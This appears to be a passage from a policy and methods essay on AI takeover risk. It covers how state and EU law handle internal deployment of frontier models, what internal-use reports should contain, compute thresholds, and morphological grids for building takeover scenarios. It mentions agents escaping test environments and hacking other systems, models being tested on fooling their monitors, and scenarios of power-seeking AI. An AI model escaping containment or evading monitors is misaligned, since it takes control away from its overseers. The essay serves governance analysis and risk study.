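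The revenue threshold leaves a more basic gap. A company that keeps its best model in-house and sells nothing may have little revenue, however capable the model is. It would still have to report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't need a framework or quarterly summaries. The laws would then impose the fewest duties on purely internal deployment, even though their internal-use clauses seem designed for that case.

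Timing is a problem even for companies that the laws fully cover. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. An early version was available inside Anthropic from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company publicly announced the model on April 7.

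If a model enters internal use at a random point in a 13-week quarter, a six-week period of internal use has a 7/13 (54%) chance of falling entirely between two reports. For a three-week period, which is how long outside testers had GPT-5 before its release, the chance is 77%. GPT-4's six months of internal use would have included two reports. A later summary could still describe a period that fell between reports, but the regulator would get it after the model had been announced or released.

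Delaney and colleagues therefore want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would tie reporting to an event instead of a fixed date, although the company would still decide what counts as "substantially".

### What a useful report would contain

The state laws give little detail on what belongs in a summary. Delaney and colleagues propose organizing it around two threats: an AI that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals a model. For each threat, the company would report on means, motive and opportunity, because serious harm requires all three.

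Evidence that an AI has the means to misbehave includes how well it does AI research and whether it can reason without revealing its thoughts. Evidence of motive includes cheating during training and the results of tests that tempt the model to misbehave. Opportunity depends on what the model can access and how closely the company monitors it. Motive is close to the old question of where misalignment comes from, while opportunity is close to privileged access, a component of internal deployment. A good report on internal use therefore needs both older and newer variables.

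*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) offers more specific questions. Does a model usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering? What share of changes to the training of future models does a human expert review? Has the company tried to get its models to fool its monitors? What share of the computing power the company uses to run AI goes to internally deployed models? A regulator would learn more from the answers than from a general statement that the risk is low.

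Both proposals also drop the requirement that a model be available only inside the company. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does "privileged tasks" in-house, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. Delaney and colleagues include public models that staff run with fewer safeguards or wider access. The evidence from July also supported the components of internal deployment better than the place of deployment. SB 53 can accommodate this broader definition because it refers to the internal *use* of a frontier model and doesn't require the model to be unreleased.

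Disclosure also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company reveals a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors may speed up their own automated research. Visible rivals pose the same danger in the 2013 race model. Details about safeguards could also help a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing short summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. An outsider with enough access can find things that a company has missed. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

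### The European dispute over testing

Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment is unsettled. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out four readings on which it does. The most direct relies on the Act's wording about putting an AI system into service, which can include a provider supplying the system for its "own use". The rules for general-purpose models refer only to placing a model on the market, but a provider that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) limits the exception for purely internal processes to models without systemic risk.

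Two research exemptions complicate this. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Apollo Research considers this exemption narrow and thinks that using AI to develop commercial models wouldn't qualify. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research interprets the Act as applying once a company starts using a system internally, but not while the company is still developing it.

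Whether a test counts as deployment therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's July runs were a borderline case. A lawyer could call them testing, but a regulator could answer that one model was already on the market and the other was already in service with OpenAI's staff.

The Commission may soon have to decide. By mid-October 2026, it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. The outlet also reported that some lawyers think the research exemption covers such testing. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

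If the exemption covers these tests, companies will have a reason to describe more of their internal use as testing. If it doesn't, they may have to follow the full rules even in early experiments that pose little danger. A rule based on what an agent can access would avoid some of this problem, because an agent connected to the internet or to research computers can cause the same damage whether or not the company calls its use testing.

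### Training compute as a contrasting choice

The state clauses on internal use apply only to models that pass the training compute threshold. Legislators favor compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a single number is easier to apply than a word like "extensively". But compute matters for safety mainly as a rough guide to what a model can do, and that relationship changes as training becomes more efficient.

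In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 doesn't treat models below that threshold as frontier models. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but its duties on internal use cover only models above the threshold. It could therefore use a highly capable model for its own research without having to include it in a quarterly summary.

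Efficiency gains make this more likely over time. If the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. A threshold that was right at the start would miss equally capable models within a year.

The same threshold can also become too broad. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will probably be behind the frontier by then. Europe's lower threshold has this problem sooner. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter said, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety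 & Security Chapter* page, that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years, and they urged the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability.

Legislators can revise a number set in law. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can change it. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if a definition covers them, how complicated it is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

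The three tests don't cover these qualities, and a variable can do well on the tests and badly on these qualities, or the reverse. Compute is simple and known early, but a developer can stay below the threshold without making its model any less dangerous. The components of internal deployment are more closely connected to the danger but hard for outsiders to check. A law could use compute or research spending to identify companies at the frontier, then apply its duties to any capable model those companies let write training code or access research computers. California already uses a similar two-step design, but its second step covers only the models that passed the first.

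## What more variables cost: building scenarios from a grid

The three tests apply to one variable at a time. A variable that passes them still adds work, because anyone who compares scenarios has to consider it together with all the others, and the number of combinations grows quickly. This is easiest to see in a method that lists every combination before anyone writes a story.

### From variables to scenarios

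General morphological analysis builds scenarios from a grid of possibilities, in five steps:

1. List the variables, often called dimensions or parameters.
2. Give each variable its possible values.
3. Form every combination that takes one value from each variable.
4. Strike out combinations containing values that can't go together.
5. Group the rest into a few scenarios worth writing.

Suppose an analyst uses takeoff speed (gradual or sudden), competitive pressure (low or high) and visibility (low or high). These give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Gradual scenarios usually depend on high competitive pressure, so the analyst might remove the two combinations that pair gradual takeoff with low pressure. The analyst might then decide that pressure and visibility hardly matter when takeoff is sudden and merge the four sudden combinations into one, which leaves three scenarios.

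In the fourth step, the analyst checks pairs of values instead of reading whole scenarios. Three variables with two values each form three pairs of variables, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 12 checks. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, gives three reasons for striking out a combination. The values may contradict each other logically, they may be very unlikely to occur together in practice, or the analyst may exclude them on normative grounds. Ritchey wants normative exclusions to be used with care and clearly labelled. He reports that these checks can remove 90% or even 99% of a typical grid.

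| Grid | Combinations | Pairs of scenarios to compare | Checks between pairs of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables with two values each | 8 | 28 | 12 |
| Seven variables with two values each | 128 | 8,128 | 84 |
| Ten variables with five values each | 9,765,625 | About 48 trillion | 1,125 |

The second row shows the effect of adding four two-valued variables to a framework of three. The checks increase sevenfold, which is tedious but manageable, while the comparisons increase 290-fold. Even if twenty published scenarios each occupied a different cell of the larger grid, they would fill only 16% of it, and nobody could tell from the list whether the other cells were empty because those futures are impossible or because no one had written about them.

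Controlled comparisons also become rare. To see what one variable does, a reader needs two scenarios that differ only in that variable. In the grid of eight, each scenario forms such a pair with three of the other seven, or 43%. In the grid of 128, it does so with seven of the other 127, or under 6%. Twenty scenarios chosen at random from the larger grid would include about ten controlled pairs, or one or two for each variable. Veld had to write a variant of "AI 2027" to get even an approximate controlled pair.

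The four older variables, with two values each, give 16 combinations, and adding the four newer ones gives 256. If the newer variables only redescribed the older ones, so that an older variable completely fixed the value of each newer one, the consistency checks would reduce the 256 back to 16, and the additions would add only the time spent on the checks. If only one value of each older variable fixed the value of its newer counterpart, three of the four combinations in each pair would be possible, and 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations would remain.

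### Fourteen dimensions and 15 million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried the method on a very large grid. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions. Six concern the technology, including its capability, how widely it spreads, and the speed and timing of the transition. Three concern race dynamics and the main risks, and five concern control, including who develops the first advanced system, in which region, and under what governance. Each dimension has three or four possible values, which they call conditions. Race dynamics, for example, can be cooperation, isolation, monopolisation or an arms race.

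Four dimensions have four conditions and ten have three, so the number of combinations is

4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544.

Kilian and colleagues count 47 conditions, but their table lists 46, which gives this total. If consistency checks removed 99% of the grid, more than 150,000 scenarios would remain.

They asked AI researchers, risk analysts and members of online alignment forums to rate every condition from 0 to 100, and received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact on society and security. Some respondents found the impact questions too speculative to answer with confidence. The highest impact scores went to a fast takeoff (88), an arms race (86) and AI that seeks influence (84). The conditions rated most likely were that the United States or Europe would develop advanced AI first (78), and that the main dangers would be system failures and misaligned goals (74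 each). A fast takeoff scored only 45 for likelihood.

The study ended with four scenarios:

| Scenario | How AI develops | Arrival of advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slowly, outside the big companies, as countries turn inward | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyberattacks |
| Accelerating Change | At moderate speed, among competing technology giants | 2042–2062 | Institutions that can't keep up |
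| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Through many interacting agents of limited ability | 2042–2062 | Misaligned goals in a runaway network |
| Emergence | Very fast, in one secretive project outside the West during an arms race | Before 2042 | AI that seeks power |

Kilian and colleagues rated Emergence the least likely of the four and the most severe.

Kilian and colleagues went from 15 million combinations to four scenarios without sorting the combinations themselves. They took conditions two at a time and averaged their scores. An algorithm then grouped pairs with similar averages. The researchers chose the number of groups, assigned each condition to the group where it scored highest, and wrote a story around each group's conditions.

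The consistency checks did little to narrow the set of scenarios either. The study used 1,120 pairs, but 46 conditions in 14 dimensions can form only 981 different pairs. The extra pairs may come from three superintelligence scenarios in the appendix. Counting those as a fifteenth dimension would raise the maximum to 1,119. On that reading, the study excluded hardly any pairs as implausible.

Two conditions can have similar scores without belonging in the same future. The grouping separated low scores from high ones, so the scenarios run from mild to severe. It also produced odd mixtures. Accelerating Change, for example, combines intense competition between nations with fairly good safety standards. Kilian and colleagues call this less intuitive, but they see a benefit in producing combinations that other scenario writers seldom consider.

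Even with fourteen dimensions, the grid leaves out some of what takeover scenarios depend on. No dimension covers how much outsiders can see, and the list of things that could accelerate progress omits AI doing AI research. "Centralised diffusion", in which one laboratory or government programme keeps the system to itself, does come close to internal deployment.

### Scenario sets with few variables

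In a 2024 post on scenario planning for the research group Convergence Analysis, Corin Katzke puts the limit for reasoning through a grid by hand at around four to six variables, depending on how many values each has. The four older variables are within that limit, but all eight together exceed it.

The post describes a legal study by Hua and Belfield of how well European competition law would work in different AI futures. Its five variables formed 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations, too many to examine one by one, so they examined each variable separately and missed the interactions. For example, someone might prefer AI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, and prefer alignment to be easy rather than hard, yet want AI sooner if alignment turns out to be easy. Studying timelines alone would not show that the preferred timeline depends on how hard alignment is.

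*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents a set that looks much simpler. Its five scenarios are called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and each has two endings. *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' version for general readers, arranges them by two variables: whether automated research makes progress fast or leaves it gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors control development. Policymakers can remember two variables, but two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, too few to separate five scenarios, let alone ten endings.

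The two variables organise the resulting scenarios, which were built from a larger grid. The Centre for Future Generations, the European think tank behind the study, describes starting with 25 parameters that could change major policy decisions. It kept nine that were as causally independent of one another as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. These include whether AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, whether one developer has a lead of at least a year, whether the United States and China have both launched huge projects to outpace each other, and whether a binding international treaty restricts development.

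Nine such questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The methodology sets out four exclusions, which leave 210. One rules out an arms race without automated AI research, because the researchers doubted that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without it. Another involves three variables at once, so checking only pairs would have missed it. The researchers then discussed the 210 combinations and grouped them into about ten storylines, so judgement reduced the number by a larger factor than the logical exclusions did. Then 20 outside experts commented on the drafts. The Arms Race scenario got its second ending because some of them thought that rivalry might lead to a long stand-off instead of a war.

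The researchers left out one case they thought quite possible, powerful open models without large-scale misuse, because misuse was more relevant to policy. That is a reasonable choice for a briefing, and they were open about it. But a reader who counted outcomes across the scenarios would overestimate how often open models lead to disaster.

The choice of the nine core parameters also bears on whether the newer variables are older ones renamed. The researchers included automated AI research and dropped discontinuous takeoff, which they thought mostly affected the chance of misalignment. They therefore kept a newer variable over the older one it supposedly restates. But the yes-or-no form treats a speedup of 2.9 times the same as none, so it misses the partial automation that forecasters were trying to measure in 2026.

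*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler scheme, which places 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). It then divides the scenarios into three degrees. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The line between the first two comes from the economic threshold that American agencies use to identify national-level emergencies.

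This lets officials compare a rogue trading program with human extinction on one chart and discourages them from treating every malfunction as a catastrophe. However, both axes describe how bad the outcome is, so they can't help predict a takeover. Stix and colleagues also used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, so it's unclear whether the chart has two dimensions. They left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain. That excludes scenarios in which people gradually hand over control and survive, such as the first part of "What failure looks like".

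### Judging long descriptions

Extra variables also make scenarios harder to judge, because each added detail makes a scenario less probable but can make it seem more convincing. If seven details each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is about 21%.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the problem in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second. A suspension can happen with or without an invasion, so the two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.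 Judging them more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and people judged how good the story was rather than how likely it was.

Averaging likelihood scores, as the survey by Kilian and colleagues does, produces the same error. Human-level AI scored 51% and a competitive takeoff scored 55%, so the pair received 53%. That is higher than the score for human-level AI alone, although the pair can't occur without it. Under this rule, adding a condition to a scenario doesn't in itself lower its score.

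More categories can also raise a total. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students to estimate the share of American deaths due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students estimated the shares for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. People think of more ways an event could happen when its parts are spelled out than when they hear only a general description. Similarly, an expert who gives separate probabilities for takeover through internal deployment, racing and automated research may reach a higher total than one who answers a single question about takeover. The two figures aren't comparable, but the higher one isn't necessarily wrong, since the single question may have led the other expert to overlook something.

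The ratings from 2022 show a similar pattern. Advanced AI could arrive within 20 years, in 20 to 40 years, after more than 40 years or never, so the likelihoods of the first three should total at most 100%. They scored 42%, 66% and 43%, a total of 151%. The likelihood scores add up to 166% on average across the ten dimensions with three conditions, and to 202% across the four dimensions with four. The scores therefore can't serve as probabilities. Unpacking may explain part of the excess, but the researchers had told people to rate each condition independently, and someone who put every answer near the middle of the scale would produce much the same totals.

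Expertise offers limited protection against giving detailed scenarios too much weight. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada. Afterwards, their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes tended to add up to more than 100%. The effect was larger among "foxes", flexible thinkers who draw on many ideas and were the better forecasters in most of Tetlock's other work. They could imagine how almost any scenario might come true, so they gave too many of them too much weight. People who write takeover scenarios to keep an open mind should expect the same difficulty.

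Scenario exercises have a different purpose, and the Centre for Future Generations avoided the problem by not assigning likelihoods. That works for testing whether a policy holds up in several futures, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide which future to spend money on.

Readers are also more likely to disagree about how to classify a scenario when there are more variables. Suppose two readers agree on each variable 90% of the time, independently of the other variables. They will describe a scenario the same way on every variable 73% of the time with three variables, 48% with seven and 23% with fourteen. If each reader then lists the published scenarios that share a cell, their lists will often differ because they classified the same scenarios differently.

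More values per variable also make agreement harder, because they add boundaries to dispute. In the 2022 survey, "less than 20 years" means before 2040, while "20 to 40 years" means between 2035 and 2070, so AI that arrives in 2037 fits both. The survey also has two kinds of moderate takeoff that can last equally long and differ mainly in whether people saw the change coming and competed for it. Respondents gave both the same likelihood, 55%. Some of the apparent loss of agreement is harmless, because two people guessing at random would agree half the time on a variable with two equally common values but only a fifth of the time on one with five. Researchers usually correct for this before deciding that a finer scale is less reliable. But the correction doesn't fix unclear definitions, which some of the newer variables have. For example, readers could easily disagree about whether OpenAI's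 tests in July 2026 were a case of internal deployment.

### Making the grid smaller

Extra variables add less work than the number of cells implies if the variables tend to move together. Kilian and colleagues found two large clusters among their conditions. One contains mostly slower transitions and AI spread among many actors. The other combines fast takeoff with centralised control, an arms race, weak governance and arrival within 20 years. If real futures follow the same pattern, most of the 15 million cells are very unlikely, and a few scenarios can represent the others.

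That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the clusters show which ratings go together, not which outcomes would occur together. A respondent who is pessimistic about everything will rate fast takeoff and weak governance similarly whether or not one leads to the other. Convergence Analysis warns that the four scenarios are only as predictive as expert forecasts. The fourteen dimensions also form 91 pairs, and experts are unlikely to agree on how every pair is related.

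Correlation also makes the variables harder to test. Suppose each of the four newer variables matches its older counterpart in 90% of futures, independently of the other pairs. Then all four pairs match in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of futures, which fall into just 16 of the 256 cells. Discarding the other 240 cells would rule out the prediction test, because they contain every case where a newer variable differs from its older counterpart, such as a company that opens all its records to inspectors but uses its best model only in-house. The Centre for Future Generations discarded cases like these when it excluded arms races without automated research, so its scenarios can't show what an arms race does when people still do the research.

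A diagram of causes is one alternative to a grid. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a 2022 report by Clarke and colleagues, connects 26 variables with arrows showing which influence which. A reader can change one variable and follow the consequences without listing any combinations. Katzke considers this approach fragile, because the diagram has to be right from the start, and nobody has observed the process it describes.

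Nesting keeps the grid but adds the finer questions only where they apply. The racing scenarios are a good example, because competitive pressure is high in all of them.

| | "AI 2027", race ending | "AI 2027", slowdown ending | Three-company variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | High | High | High |
| If high: lead over American rivals | 3–9 months | 3–9 months | 1 month |
| If high: does the leader slow down? | No | Yes | Only when the president orders a shutdown |

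Suppose each of the two finer questions has two possible answers, a long or short lead for one and yes or no for the other. If they are separate variables, they combine with the two values of competitive pressure to give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. If they are nested under "high", there are four kinds of high pressure and one of low, for a total of five. The other three older variables have two values each, which gives 8 combinations, so the whole grid has 8 × 5 = 40 cells instead of 8 × 8 = 64.

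The saving in cells is modest, but older scenarios also stay comparable, which is the bigger advantage. Someone comparing "AI 2027" with a story from 2019 can use the first row alone, because the older story probably never specified a lead in months. The finer questions also don't leave blanks in scenarios where nobody is competing. Two readers who disagree about whether the leader slowed down can still agree that the pressure was high.

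Persona misalignment is even easier to nest, as a third value beside outer and inner misalignment. But nesting works only if the finer variable matters under just one value of the coarse one, and R&D automation and internal deployment don't meet that condition. If R&D automation appeared only under "fast takeoff", the grid would leave out scenarios where progress is slow but a misaligned AI trains its successors. If internal deployment appeared only under "low visibility", the grid would again leave out the company with open records. A grid that nests the racing variable under "high competitive pressure", adds personas as a third origin of misalignment, and leaves the other two variables free has 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 cells, compared with 256 for the flat version.

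Arranging variables in a hierarchy doesn't by itself reduce the number of combinations. Kilian and colleagues sorted their 14 dimensions under three headings but still asked all 14 questions about every future. They acknowledged that some dimensions depend on others, and these would have been natural candidates for nesting.

A decision-maker can often ignore a variable even when it clearly affects the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator is considering a rule that would halve the chance of a disaster costing 100 units. If that chance is 10% with a gradual takeoff and 30% with a fast one, the rule saves an average of 5 units in the first case and 15 in the second. If compliance costs 2 units, the rule is worth having at either speed, so the regulator doesn't need to know which to expect, even though takeoff speed passes the prediction test. If compliance costs 8, the rule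 is worth having only with a fast takeoff, so the decision depends on which speed the regulator expects.

The Centre for Future Generations applied a similar filter when it grouped its combinations. If changing one parameter left the policy implications much the same, the researchers didn't write a separate scenario. This is probably the most effective way to keep a set small, but it makes the choice of scenarios depend on who will use them. A European official deciding whether to fund data centres might not care whether a laboratory's best model can reach the computers that train the next one. If the scenarios dropped that question, the laboratory's head of security, who would care a great deal about it, could learn little from them.
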